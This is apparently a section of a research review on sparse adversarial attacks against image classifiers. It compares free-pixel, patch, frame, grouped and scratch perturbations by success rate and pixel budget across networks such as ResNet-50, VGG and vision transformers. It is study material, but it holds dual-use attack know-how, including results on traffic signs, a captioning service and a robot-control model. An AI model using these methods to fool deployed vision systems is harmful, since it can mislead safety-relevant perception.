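These settings come from the methods' main ImageNet or CIFAR-10 experiments and are for untargeted attacks on one image. The LOAP settings are those Croce and colleagues used.

| Method | Shapes | Needs from the network | Length of a run |
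|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | scattered pixels, one patch, frame | scores | up to 10,000 queries |
| LOAP | one patch | gradients | 1,000 colour steps, each followed by four trial moves |
| Sparse-PGD | scattered pixels, rows, columns, copies of any pattern | gradients | up to 10,000 steps |
| PGDTrim | scattered pixels, several equal patches | gradients for colours, scores for positions | about 1,000 colour steps and 9,000 scoring queries, before restarts |
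| σ-zero | single colour channels | gradients | 1,000 steps |

An attacker who sees only the model's scores can still use a gradient method by changing the image slightly at random and estimating the gradient from how the scores change. This takes many queries. When Croce and colleagues adapted LOAP in this way, each step took 11 queries, so a limit of 10,000 allowed only about 900 steps with rough gradients. The adapted attack succeeded much less often than Sparse-RS.

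In some networks, even real gradients point attacks in unhelpful directions although successful attacks exist. This problem, called gradient masking, leads testers who rely on gradients to overestimate the network's robustness. Zhong and Liu found it common with scattered-pixel attacks. They blame the limit on the number of changed pixels, because cutting an image back to k changed pixels after every step can move the attack in a quite different direction from the gradient.

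In their results for one CIFAR-10 network trained against scattered pixels, which attack was far stronger depended on the shape. Random search reduced accuracy to 61.8% with 20 scattered pixels, compared with 81.7% for the better of the two versions of Sparse-PGD, which uses gradients. With a 5 by 5 patch, Sparse-PGD reduced accuracy to 26.7% and random search to 56.4%.

Croce and colleagues' earlier ImageNet tests show the same pattern. With 50 scattered pixels, VGG misclassified 87.0% of images under the gradient attack PGD₀ and 98.2% under random search. With 20 by 20 patches, LOAP with full gradients succeeded on 98.3% of images and random search on 87.8%. We would expect this if gradients are a good guide to colours but a poor guide to positions.

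The pattern has exceptions. On networks trained against other kinds of perturbation, Sparse-PGD often found more scattered-pixel attacks than random search did. It was also much stronger than random search when both had fewer than 1,000 steps, which is why Zhong and Liu could use it for training. Results for σ-zero suggest that the difficulty comes partly from how an attack handles the mask, rather than from using gradients. On one MNIST network, with 24 changed pixels, the two versions of Sparse-PGD succeeded on 62% and 68% of images, while Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.9% and σ-zero on 98.1%. σ-zero also uses gradients, but it never has to choose exactly k pixels at each step.

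It isn't clear which method is strongest overall. Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero beat Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD in nearly all their tests, but their main comparison allowed Sparse-RS only 2,000 queries, a fifth of its usual limit. They also don't describe any of their networks as trained against scattered pixels, the case where Sparse-PGD did worst. Nemcovsky and colleagues compared PGDTrim with PGD₀ and three other attacks, but not with Sparse-RS or Sparse-PGD.

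Pooling attacks, as in the previous section, works best when the methods fail for different reasons. Zhong and Liu's Sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 steps, and passes an image on to the next attack only if the previous ones failed. Sparse-PGD is also still used on its own, as in *USAD* (2026), which proposes a way to detect attacked images and tests it on Sparse-PGD attacks with budgets of 10 to 100 pixels. *SegPAR* (2026) assumes an attacker with less information, who sees only the network's final decisions and not its scores or gradients. Its few-pixel attack targets networks that label every pixel of an image.

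## How many more pixels does a contiguous attack need?

Croce and colleagues tested free pixels, patches and frames under nearly the same conditions. They attacked two ImageNet networks, VGG and ResNet-50, using 500 images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each perturbation was made for a single image, and any wrong label counted as a success. Their random search, Sparse-RS, was limited to 10,000 queries. The rows marked "gradients" show results for an attacker with full access to the network.

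| What the attacker may change | Pixels | Share of image | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 free pixels | 50 | 0.1% | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| 100 free pixels | 100 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 20 by 20 patch | 400 | 0.8% | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| 20 by 20 patch, gradients | 400 | 0.8% | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| Frame 2 pixels wide | 1,776 | 3.5% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Frame 2 pixels wide, gradients | 1,776 | 3.5% | 100% | 100% |

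These are all success rates. The paper's main results for 50 free pixels, 98.2% on VGG and 95.8% on ResNet-50, are robust errors, which also count pictures that the network got wrong before the attack. Putting them next to the success rates for patches makes the gap look slightly larger than it is. (The paper also gives the two-pixel frame 1,176 pixels, but a band of that width has 4 × 2 × 222 = 1,776.)

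With random search, a patch with eight times as many pixels as the smallest free-pixel attack fails on 12.2% of the VGG images, compared with 2.4% for the free pixels, and on 20.5% of the ResNet-50 images, compared with 5.4%. It also needs more queries, with a median of 429 on VGG compared with 88. For these black-box attacks, a patch therefore needs more than eight times as many pixels to match 50 free ones. The frame has about 35 times as many and only matches them on ResNet-50.

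### Why eight is not an exchange rate

Croce and colleagues tried only one patch size in this test, so their results don't show how large a patch must be to match the success rate of free pixels. That size also depends on how well each attack searches. On VGG, the gradient attack found working patches for 98.3% of images, slightly more than random search managed with 50 free pixels. Eight times as many pixels was therefore enough on VGG, and random search had missed many working patches. On ResNet-50, even the gradient attack's success rate stayed well below that of the free pixels.

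A better search for free pixels raises the ratio again. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that uses gradients to pick candidate pixel swaps, but keeps a swap only if it brings the network closer to a mistake. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the attack cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 to 17.2% with 20 free pixels, 3.3% with 50 and 0.9% with 100.

ResNet-50 correctly labelled about 78% of Croce and colleagues' images before the attack, judging by the difference between the reported robust error and success rate. Their 20 by 20 patches therefore reduced accuracy to about 16% with random search and 14% with gradients. The newer attack achieves a similar result with 20 free pixels, which suggests that a 400-pixel�patch needs about 20 times as many pixels for the same effect. This is a rough figure because the two papers used different images and nobody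 has improved the patch search in the same way.

Weak searches can distort the comparison far more than this. In the 2026 tests, with 50 free pixels on the same ResNet-50, the older gradient attack PGD₀ left 48.2% accuracy, while the new attack left 3.3%. Croce and colleagues had run PGD₀ with different settings, including 2,000 steps per run instead of 100, and reduced a ResNet-50 to 18.8% accuracy. Someone who relied on PGD₀ alone could easily conclude that free pixels have little or no advantage over a patch.

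In the earlier linear example, with independent random weights on a 224 by 224 picture, the best 50 free pixels do as much damage as the best patch of between 13 by 13 and 14 by 14 pixels, which uses 3.4 to 3.9 times as many pixels. Measured ratios of eight and 20 are well above that, even though clustered weights should lower the ratio. The experiments don't show why. Neighbouring pixels may partly duplicate each other in a real network, so that recolouring 400 of them has much less effect than the sum of 400 separate changes, or patch searches may still be far from finding the best patches.

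The ratio also depends on the required success rate, because success can rise steeply with size. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured this for patches on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Success was modest for patches covering up to 1% of the image, but reached 77% at 2% and 99% at 5%. A small change in the required success rate therefore hardly changes the patch size needed when that size is between 1% and 2% of the image, but raising the requirement from 77% to 99% can more than double it.

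The answer also depends on the network. In one of the 2026 tests, an XCiT (a type of transformer) trained to resist faint changes kept 26.4% accuracy against 50 free pixels and 14.5% against 100.

### The same number of pixels in blocks

Nemcovsky and colleagues kept the number of pixels fixed and varied how they were grouped. Their method, PGDTrim, could change single pixels, 2 by 2 blocks or 4 by 4 blocks. With a limit of 128 pixels, for example, it could change 128 separate pixels, 32 of the smaller blocks or eight of the larger ones.

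Free pixels fooled both a standard ResNet-50 and Inception v3, which takes larger images of 299 by 299 pixels, on every image once the budget reached 128. The researchers describe the results for blocks on these two networks as "somewhat lower", and the 4 by 4 blocks did worst on Inception v3. On a ResNet-50 trained to resist faint changes, free pixels needed a budget of 224 to reach 100%, and both kinds of block fell "significantly" behind.

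In the 2026 free-pixel results, changing 100 pixels still left a robust ResNet-50 from the same training project with 3.0% accuracy, which is consistent with complete success taking more than 100 pixels.

This is a cleaner test of grouping than the patch comparison, because the pixel counts match and the attacker has the same access to the network. But the restriction is milder. Eight blocks can still cover eight different parts of the picture, while a single patch with about the same total area, about 11 by 11 pixels, can cover only one, so it would probably do worse than the blocks did.

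Some of the shortfall may also arise because PGDTrim averages its pixel scores over many sampled masks. This blurs the difference between a block in exactly the right place and one shifted by a pixel, a problem that doesn't affect pixels that can be placed individually.

### How a frame can work without covering the object

A frame leaves the middle of the picture unchanged, so it usually hides little or none of the main object. It works by adding evidence for a wrong label.

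The last convolution in ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid of locations, each summarising part of the image. The network averages the 49 locations and computes the label scores from the average. Because the scoring step is linear, scoring each location separately and then averaging the scores would give the same result. Of the 49 locations, 24 lie along the edge.

Suppose the 25 inner locations each favour "dog" over "maypole" by 6 points, and the 24 outer ones are neutral. The average favours "dog" by about 3. If a frame makes each outer location favour "maypole" by 7, the average becomes

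(25 × 6 − 24 × 7) / 49 ≈ −0.4

and the label changes to "maypole", although the inner locations still favour "dog". In practice the frame has an even easier job, because each location also responds to pixels well outside its own square of the image, so the frame can weaken the inner locations too.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) observed this kind of outvoting inside a classifier. As an attack pushed an image towards the label "sombrero", one location after another switched to "sombrero", until together they outweighed the correct evidence elsewhere. The attack was ordinary PGD, not a frame, so the result supports the explanation only indirectly. The explanation is slightly different for VGG, which doesn't average. Its final layers give every location its own weights, and a frame can exploit the weights at the edge.

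Żołna and colleagues found that a trained frame lowers a network's accuracy far more than a random or black border does, which rules out the simplest alternative, that any unusual border confuses the network. They attacked a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 76.13%, using the same frame for all images. In the main version, which adds a border without covering any of the image, a trained frame two pixels wide cut accuracy to 0.44%, compared with 67.63% for a border of random colours and 72.9% for a black one. A trained frame one pixel wide cut it to 10.53%.

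The classifier labelled most of the attacked images "maypole". The researchers suspect this is because maypoles are colourful and therefore easy for a thin border to imitate. The attack also worked with eight target labels picked at random. Borders four pixels wide produced the chosen label on 99.66% of images on average, and on at least 99.15% for every target. On a video classifier with smaller pictures, a border of the same width cut accuracy from 85.95% to 2.05%.

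They also used Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions contributing most to a label's score. In the examples they show, the highlighted area moves from the object to the border once the frame is added. Karmon and colleagues instead computed how to restore the correct label, and found that the area needing the most change overlapped the patch in no more than 5.4% of cases. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Grad-CAM highlights what supports the current label, while the easiest way to restore the correct one may be to strengthen the real object.

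Żołna and colleagues suggest that frames do more damage per pixel than patches, but their results are hard to compare with Karmon and colleagues' patch results because the two papers attacked different networks. The one-pixel frame adds less than 2% to the image and reduces accuracy to 10.53%, while the universal patch covers about 2% and causes a wrong label on 78.9% of images. This comparison favors the frame, because the frame is extra space and the whole original picture remains. When the frame overwrote the outermost pixels instead, accuracy was 43.78%, which suggests it is weaker than the patch, but that frame had been trained for shrunken pictures with a border around them.

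### Choosing the label, or reusing the pattern

Forcing one particular label takes more pixels, whatever the shape of the attack. When Croce and colleagues let random search change any 150 pixels, it succeeded on 98.2% of images for VGG and 95.6% for ResNet-50. A 40 by 40 patch has 1,600 pixels, nearly 11 times as many, but succeeded on only 72.7% and 55.6%.

The quality of the patch search explains much more of the gap than the number of queries does. With gradients, patches of the same size succeeded on 99.4% and 94.8% of images for the two networks, about as often as the 150 free pixels. Frames three pixels wide, with 2,652 pixels, succeeded on 65.7% and 88.0% of images with random search, and on 100% for both networks with gradients. The free-pixel attack had 100,000 queries and the patch attack 50,000, but this difference doesn't explain the gap, because the free-pixel attack had already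 reached about 90% and 80% success after 20,000 queries.

Croce and colleagues tested universal attacks with patches and frames but not with free pixels, so their results don't show how many more pixels a contiguous universal attack needs. They do show that the better contiguous shape can differ between networks. In tests with random search and ten target labels, a 50 by 50 patch succeeded on 70.8% of images on VGG but only 30.4% on ResNet-50. A frame six pixels wide, with about twice as many pixels, succeeded on 55.5% on VGG and 65.3% on ResNet-50.

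Average success rates conceal large differences between labels. On ResNet-50, the patch produced "digital clock" 92.5% of the time but never produced "colobus", a kind of monkey. Better optimisation removes most of the shortfall here too. Patches made with the network's gradients worked on 99.6% of new images for VGG and 94.9% for ResNet-50.

Karmon and colleagues' 2018 experiments help explain why a reusable patch has to be larger or succeed less often. The team first made patches for one image and one position, usually near a corner, with pixel values that could go beyond the range of real colours. These patches produced the chosen label in 91% of cases and some wrong label in 98%. But moving a patch by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence.

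A universal patch can't rely on such exact alignment. The researchers trained theirs on 100 images, with a new random position at each step. With valid colours, the 74.1% success rate given earlier drops to 28.3% if the network must also be at least 90% confident in the target label. Some targets were much easier than others. On pictures of bananas, the target label's average score was 0.98 for "baseball" but 0.06 for "volcano". Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate a local texture more easily than an overall structure.

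Brown and colleagues' printable patches also had to work at different sizes and rotations, which helps explain why they needed about 10% of the image.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many recent patch papers don't isolate how many extra pixels contiguity requires, because their patches must also look natural or go unnoticed. *IAP* (2025) makes hard-to-see patches that succeeded against a Swin transformer 72.2% of the time when they covered 2% of the image and 99.4% when they covered 14%. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) trains a generator to make realistic patches that force a chosen label. On a ResNet, the success rate was close to 100% with patches of 64 by 64 pixels, or about 8% of a 224 by 224 image. Patches that can look like coloured noise can be much smaller, as the 20 by 20 patches on VGG showed.

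*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) keeps the patch's colours fixed and studies where to put it. A ready-made 10 by 10 patch fooled a ResNet-18 on 18% of images when placed at random and on 27% when placed using an automatic outline of the object. (The paper says the patch covers 2% of the image, but 100 pixels are 0.2% at the usual image size.) Croce and colleagues fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images with 100 freely placed pixels. Much of that difference must come from colour, since their attack chose new colours for every image.

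*CaptionFool* (2026) seems to reverse the usual order, in which scattered attacks need fewer pixels. It attacks an image-captioning model that first divides each picture into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. Rewriting seven whole tiles, 1.2% of the image, reliably produced a chosen caption. A version that scattered its changes across the picture had to alter 25% to 35% of the pixels for similar success.

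However, an attacker free to choose any pixels could choose the 1.2% that the seven tiles cover, and so never needs more than that. The scattered version uses more pixels because it spreads its changes out to look more natural, and because of the search it uses.

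## What do group-sparse attacks, strokes and several small patches show?

Some attacks favour clusters of pixels without fixing the number of clusters, and others draw thin lines. Both kinds fall between a single patch and completely free pixels. A patch may need so many pixels because they all touch or because they all fall in one small part of the picture, and these attacks help separate the two explanations.

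### A price for each group

Most group-sparse attacks have no pixel budget. They minimise a cost that rises with the number of groups they disturb. In StrAttack, the 2018 method of Xu and colleagues, the cost is

f(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖² + τ Σ_g ‖δ_g‖

Here δ is the change to the image, δ_g is the part of it inside group g, and f falls as the network gets closer to the wrong label. The length ‖δ_g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in that group. The weight γ sets the penalty for large changes, and τ the penalty for changing a group.

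Most groups stay unchanged because the penalty uses the length of each group's change without squaring it. A squared penalty would add almost nothing for a tiny change, so the attack would change every group a little. With unsquared lengths, even the smallest change adds τ per unit of length, so a group stays exactly as it was if changing it would help the attack by less than that. Other attacks add a fixed penalty λ for every group with any change.

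When the groups are separate tiles and each altered tile adds a fixed penalty, changes cluster because the attack can alter the rest of a tile without further penalty. Overlapping windows also encourage clustering across tile boundaries. Suppose the groups are all the 4 by 4 windows in the picture. A pixel away from the border lies in 16 of them. Changing the pixel beside it as well affects only four more windows, while changing a distant pixel affects another 16. Sixteen pixels in a square block affect 49 windows, compared with 256 if the pixels are far apart.

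### Four ways to minimise the cost

StrAttack uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easy ones. The attack keeps several copies of the perturbation and gives each copy one job. One copy shrinks to satisfy the size penalty, and another stays within the permitted colours. A third handles the groups, multiplying each by

max(0, 1 − τ / (ρ‖δ_g‖))

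where ρ controls how strongly the copies must agree. If τ/ρ is 0.2, a group of length 0.15 becomes zero and a group of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.3. A last copy takes a gradient step that lowers f, while the other copies pull it towards themselves. The method records how far the copies still disagree and pulls harder in the next round.

The group formula only works if no pixel belongs to two groups, so for overlapping windows Xu and colleagues give each window its own copy of the perturbation. This takes much more memory. Overlapping windows also led to more changes in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where StrAttack changed an average of 562 of the 3,072 channel values, compared with 487 for separate tiles. Most of their experiments use separate tiles, which are 2 by 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 13 by 13 on ImageNet.

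In *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021) apply a flat penalty to each changed group. They start with a penalty high enough to prevent any change, then lower it in stages until the network gives the wrong label. Each stage starts from the previous solution. After each gradient step, the attack keeps a group's changes only if their benefit exceeds the current penalty, and otherwise resets the whole group to zero.

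*GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) forms clusters of changed pixels without predefined groups such as StrAttack's tiles or the homotopy attack's small regions of similar colour. It starts with a separate penalty for changing each pixel. After each step, it blurs the map of changed pixels, lowers the penalty wherever the blurred map is above zero, and can raise it elsewhere, so clusters grow outwards from the first useful pixels. It then fixes the set of pixels and adjusts only their colours, while penalizing the overall size of the change.

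ATOS, the 2025 method of Heshmati and colleagues, covers single channels, pixels and larger groups with one formula:

Σ_g (1 − exp(−‖δ_g‖² / 2σ²))

When σ is very small, each changed group adds almost exactly 1, however slight the change, so the sum is roughly the number of changed groups. The attack therefore minimises the number of changed channels if each group is one colour channel, and the number of changed pixels if each group holds a pixel's three channels. If the groups are sliding windows, it produces clusters. The attack starts with a larger σ, for which the penalty is smooth and bowl-shaped, and repeatedly halves it, because starting with a tiny σ would give the gradient method almost no gradient to follow.

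The papers measure grouping differently. Sadiku and colleagues count connected clusters of changed pixels, and Zhu and colleagues count changed regions. Heshmati and colleagues count the overlapping 8 by 8 windows that contain a change.

| Attack | Classifier and data | Goal | Average change | Average grouping | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrAttack | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | any wrong label | 118 pixels | 7.5 clusters | 100% |
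| GSE | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | any wrong label | 42 pixels | 1.7 clusters | 100% |
| Homotopy | small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | chosen label | 502 channel values | 5.5 of 80 regions | 100% |
| ATOS | small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | any wrong label | 15 pixels | 146 windows | 100% |
| StrAttack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | any wrong label | 7,265 pixels | 15.3 clusters | 100% |
| GSE | ResNet-50, ImageNet | any wrong label | 1,629 pixels | 8.4 clusters | 100% |
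| Homotopy | Inception v3, ImageNet | chosen label | 7,711 channel values | 8.7 of 423 regions | 100% |
| ATOS | ResNet-152, ImageNet | any wrong label | 666 pixels | 998 windows | 100% |

The StrAttack rows come from Sadiku and colleagues' tests, so only the StrAttack and GSE rows are directly comparable. Results also vary a lot with the test settings. When Heshmati and colleagues ran GSE on ResNet-152, it changed 558 pixels on average, about a third of the ResNet-50 figure, and succeeded on 98.4% of images.

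### What grouping costs

ATOS gives the most useful comparison because it can run with or without groups. When any wrong label counted as a success and colours could change freely, grouping raised the average number of changed pixels from 6 to 15 on the small CIFAR-10 network, from 98 to 666 on ResNet-152 and from 211 to 860 on a vision transformer. When the attack had to produce the label the network considered least likely, grouping multiplied that number by three to just over five. The homotopy attack, which caps each change at 5% of the colour range, changed about three times as many channel values with groups as without.

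The sevenfold increase on ResNet-152 is close to the eightfold difference between Croce and colleagues' 50 free pixels and their 400-pixel patch. ATOS's clusters also seem nearly as compact as a patch. ATOS averages 666 pixels and 998 windows, while a single 26 by 26 square has 676 pixels and touches 1,089 windows. This comparison is rough because the averages cover images that may need very different numbers of pixels. The window counts may also be wrong, because on the transformer they exactly equal the pixel counts in both tests, which looks like a copying error.

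These ratios probably overstate how many more pixels a grouped attack needs. In group mode, ATOS does not penalize changing extra pixels inside a window it has already selected, so a successful grouped attack with fewer pixels may exist.

### Why the result is not a sticker

The weights penalize changes to pixels but don't limit how many can change, so the number varies by image. In GSE's targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the average was 30 pixels for the easiest wrong label and 162 for the hardest. An average of 1,629 pixels at 100% success therefore can't be compared directly with a patch that always has 400. A tester would need to know how many images the attack fooled using 400 pixels or fewer.

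The colour changes are also often faint. GSE's average total change on ResNet-50 has a length of 1.5. Assuming colours run from 0 to 1, that is about five steps out of 255 per channel in the changed pixels, which helps explain why GSE needs so many more pixels than the free-pixel attacks. The homotopy attack's cap is about 13 steps, while Sharif and colleagues measured an average error of 22.9 from printing and scanning alone. Even with a perfect printer, the attacker would have to line up several irregular pieces on the one picture they were made for.

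### Do grouped changes explain the classifier's decision?

Xu and colleagues argue that grouped perturbations reveal which parts of a picture matter to the classifier. They test this with an interpretability score,

‖B ⊙ δ‖ / ‖δ‖

where B is 1 at the positions that some other method marks as important and 0 elsewhere. The score is 1 if all the changes fall on marked positions. With B taken from class activation maps, which highlight the regions that support a label, StrAttack averaged 0.77 on 500 ImageNet examples. The C&W attack, which changes nearly every pixel slightly, averaged 0.65.

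That is a modest difference, and the score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If B marked half the image, changing every pixel by the same amount would score about 0.71. When Xu and colleagues took B from saliency maps instead, they conceded that the improvement didn't look significant, though StrAttack achieved it with far fewer changes. Sadiku and colleagues report higher saliency scores for GSE than for five other attacks, including Sparse-RS. But saliency maps are built from the network's gradients, and GSE, unlike Sparse-RS, also follows gradients, so some agreement between GSE and the maps is expected whether or not the maps explain anything.

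Zhu and colleagues weaken the claim by reporting that their attack, without groups, sometimes chose pixels away from the object because those did more to change the label. Grouping made it choose the regions with the largest total effect, which usually covered the object. The sensible-looking location is therefore partly a result of the grouping rule, and the individual pixels the network is most sensitive to may be elsewhere.

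One of their examples, a picture labelled "killer whale", is more encouraging. The changes and the activation map both suggested that the network had come to associate the whale with its trainer. A grouped attack can apparently expose such a shortcut, although the evidence is only one picture.

A successful grouped attack proves only that changing one region is enough to change the label. If that region is also the basis for the original decision, covering it with grey should usually change the label, and equally small changes elsewhere should usually fail. Frame attacks already cast doubt on this claim, since they change the label by altering the border while the object stays intact. Transfer to other networks is a more independent check, because features that matter in the picture should matter to more than one classifier. Perturbations that Xu and colleagues made for Inception v3 put the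 chosen label among DenseNet-121's top five 26% of the time, compared with 15% for C&W. On ResNet-50 the gap was smaller, at 25% and 23%.

Heshmati and colleagues claim, more narrowly, that on ordinary networks their perturbations reflect how the model processes the image and need not mean anything to a person. On two networks trained to resist attacks, the grouped changes looked more like parts of the object named by the new label, so they could show what would have to be different for the network to label the image "snail", for example. The two networks produced different changes for that same label. Their interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is a few pictures that the researchers judged by eye.

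### Scratches

A line can be connected without being compact. Giulivi, Jere and colleagues, in *Adversarial Scratches*, use Bézier curves one pixel wide as the mask. Three points define each curve:

B(t) = (1 − t)²P₀ + 2(1 − t)tP₁ + t²P₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from P₀ to P₂, bending towards P₁. The attacker searches over nine numbers per scratch, six for the coordinates of the points and three for the colour. Like Sparse-RS, the attack uses only the eight extreme colours. If a curve exceeds the length limit, the attack cuts it shorter. A black-box optimiser then tries new values, using up to 10,000 queries per image.

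The results below are for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images. The patch result comes from Croce and colleagues, who used an equivalent setup.

| What the attacker may change | Average pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One 20 by 20 patch | 400 | 79.5% |
| One scratch of up to 400 pixels | 187 | 89.6% |
| Two scratches of up to 200 pixels each | 280 | 96.6% |
| Three scratches of up to 133 pixels each | 332 | 97.9% |
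| Five scratches of up to 80 pixels each | 373 | 97.9% |
| Any 400 pixels | 400 | 99.9% |
| One scratch of up to 50 pixels | at most 50 | 55.8% |
| Any 50 pixels | 50 | 83.9% |

Much of the lead over the patch comes from the optimiser. When Giulivi and colleagues used random search for the three scratches, as Croce and colleagues had for the patch, success fell from 97.9% to 83.6%. The shape probably helps as well, though, because even with full access to the gradients Croce and colleagues' patches succeeded on only 82.2% of ResNet-50 images. A single scratch did better than that without gradients, and with less than half as many pixels. (The 83.9% for 50 free pixels is also below the 94.6% that Croce and colleagues reported, so the gap at that budget may be larger than the table suggests.)

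The scratches work with very little freedom in colour or shape. Three scratches of the same colour succeeded on 97.6% of images, and straight lines succeeded on 96.3%. Restricting each scratch to a colour already in the picture reduced success to 87.7%. Giulivi and colleagues credit the small search space, which helps explain why scratches are easy to find. Three scratches have 27 parameters, while 400 free pixels have 2,000.

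On photographs of traffic signs, with changes allowed only on the sign itself, three scratches succeeded 100% of the time and a patch 97.5%. The scratches needed a median of 6 queries, compared with 195 for the patch. Giulivi and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's image-captioning service with one picture. After six iterations, the caption changed from a plane flying in the sky to "A green and white rocket".

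A thin scratch is easier to remove with a median filter than a square patch is. A 3 by 3 median filter replaces each channel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. A straight scratch fills only three of the nine positions, so the filter usually removes it, whereas most pixels in a 20 by 20 patch are surrounded only by other patch pixels. The filter restored the correct label on 77.1% of the scratched images and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.7 percentage points. Giulivi and colleagues expect that extended versions of the attack might get past it.

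In an earlier version of the work, Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019) forced a chosen label on 98.77% of ImageNet images with scratches covering less than 5% of the picture. *Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023) uses only black strokes and penalises the area they cover. It also applies random shifts and distortions during optimisation, so that a person can redraw the doodle by hand and still fool the classifier.

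### Cluster size or number of locations?

The single scratch is one connected region, like a patch, yet it fools more images with fewer pixels. Connectedness therefore can't be the main reason the patch is weaker on this network. A more likely reason is that a square concentrates its pixels in one place.

In ResNet-50's first layer, for example, each filter covers a window of 7 by 7 pixels. A straight horizontal line of 187 pixels touches about twice as many of these windows as a 20 by 20 patch, but changes far fewer pixels in each. If slightly disturbing many windows does more harm than completely overwriting fewer, the line should be the more effective attack.

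Perturbing a few separate places may be enough to recover most of the success an attack loses when its pixels must be grouped together. Nemcovsky and colleagues' small blocks did only somewhat worse than free pixels on standard networks, and three scratches came within two percentage points of 400 free pixels. Five scratches did no better than three, but success was already so high that there was little room for improvement. With only 50 pixels, a scratch is too short to reach much of the picture, and it does much worse than free pixels.

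These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of the number of locations. Adding scratches also added pixels, and ATOS's two modes minimise different quantities. A cleaner test would divide 400 pixels into one 20 by 20 square, four 10 by 10 squares or sixteen 5 by 5 squares, and use the same search for each. The effect could also depend on how the network was trained. On Zhong and Liu's networks trained against scattered pixels, one 5 by 5 patch did more damage than two 3 by 3 patches, but it also covered more pixels (25, against at most 18).

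## Does the classifier's architecture decide which shape works better?

Most of the attacks so far targeted convolutional networks, which process a picture through small overlapping windows. Vision transformers divide the picture into separate tiles, and several research groups have suggested that this changes which shape of attack works better.

### Windows and tiles

In a convolutional network, a pixel at first affects only the windows that contain it, and its influence widens layer by layer. A typical vision transformer divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then mix the tokens through self-attention. In simplified form, the new token i is a weighted sum of all the old tokens,

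yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(Zᵢₘ)

where Zᵢⱼ is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1, so a tile that attracts more attention leaves less for the others. A change to one tile can affect every token within a single layer.

### Sixteen pixels on six models

Botocan and colleagues attacked six models. Four of them classify a picture by choosing the best-matching caption from many, such as "a photo of a dog". Of these, ALIGN uses a convolutional image encoder, while CLIP, AltCLIP and GroupViT use transformers. The other two models, ResNet-50 and VAN-base, are convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet.

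For each model, the researchers took 100 ImageNet pictures that it labelled correctly and changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels of the preprocessed image. The pixels could lie anywhere, or had to form a square, a row, a column or one of two diagonals. Differential evolution, the method behind the one-pixel attack, improved 300 candidates over 100 rounds, using 30,000 queries per picture. As a baseline, the researchers drew the same number of candidates at random.

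Free pixels worked best on most models. In targeted attacks with 16 pixels, they succeeded on 68% of images for CLIP, compared with 50% for a square, and on more than 55% for GroupViT, compared with 47%. They also worked best on ResNet-50 and VAN-base, where no attack exceeded 45% and 25% respectively. Rows, columns and diagonals usually did worse than both free pixels and squares, and on ResNet-50 and VAN-base they did about as well as random guessing.

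ALIGN was the clear exception. A 4 by 4 square produced the chosen label on 74% of pictures and some wrong label on 99%, although it covered less than 0.02% of the image. Free pixels came second in the untargeted test, slightly above the 85% that random squares achieved. On AltCLIP, the square was slightly ahead with 16 pixels and behind with 4 and 9, but the test used only 100 pictures, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

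Botocan and colleagues attribute the results to how each kind of network processes the image. Scattered pixels can disturb many of a transformer's tokens at once, while a small square disturbs only a few. They suggest that in a convolutional network, a square corrupts a whole filter window, and the damage then spreads to deeper layers. ALIGN's encoder uses 3 by 3 filters. The targeted success rate of the square attack on ALIGN rose from 58% to 71% when the square grew from 2 by 2 to 3 by 3 pixels, but only to 74% at 4 by 4.

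The filter evidence is thin. Free pixels also improved over the first of those steps, from 57% to 64%, though they have no window to fill. A 4 by 4 square fills four 3 by 3 windows completely and a 3 by 3 square fills just one, so it isn't obvious why the gains should slow down there. ResNet-50 is also built largely from 3 by 3 filters, and free pixels won on it. (The researchers attribute VAN-base's resistance to squares to its filters, which have gaps between the pixels they read.)

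### What the square's win on ALIGN can mean

A free-pixel attack can change any 16 pixels, including those in a 4 by 4 square, so the best free-pixel attack on ALIGN also succeeds on at least 99 of the 100 pictures, but the search didn't find it.

The free-pixel search was harder because it had to set five numbers per pixel, as in the one-pixel attack, while a square needs three per pixel for colour and only two in total for its position.

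| Pixels changed | Numbers to search, free pixels | Numbers to search, square |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 14 |
| 9 | 45 | 29 |
| 16 | 80 | 50 |

Free pixels can be arranged in more ways than a square, and both searches had the same 30,000 queries, so we would expect free pixels to fall behind as the number of pixels grows. On ALIGN, they nearly tied with the square at 4 pixels and trailed by seven points at 9. On AltCLIP, they lost their lead at 16. But on CLIP, they led by 17 points at 4 pixels and 18 at 16, so the larger search space doesn't always have this effect.

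The random baselines are more informative about the networks themselves, because they measure how common successful attacks of each shape are, without a search that could get stuck. On ALIGN, random squares did much better than any other random shape. On GroupViT, random free pixels beat random squares by about ten points with 16 pixels. The architectural explanation is therefore partly right. Networks differ in how often a square works compared with the same number of scattered pixels, and this affects which shape a limited search finds more easily.

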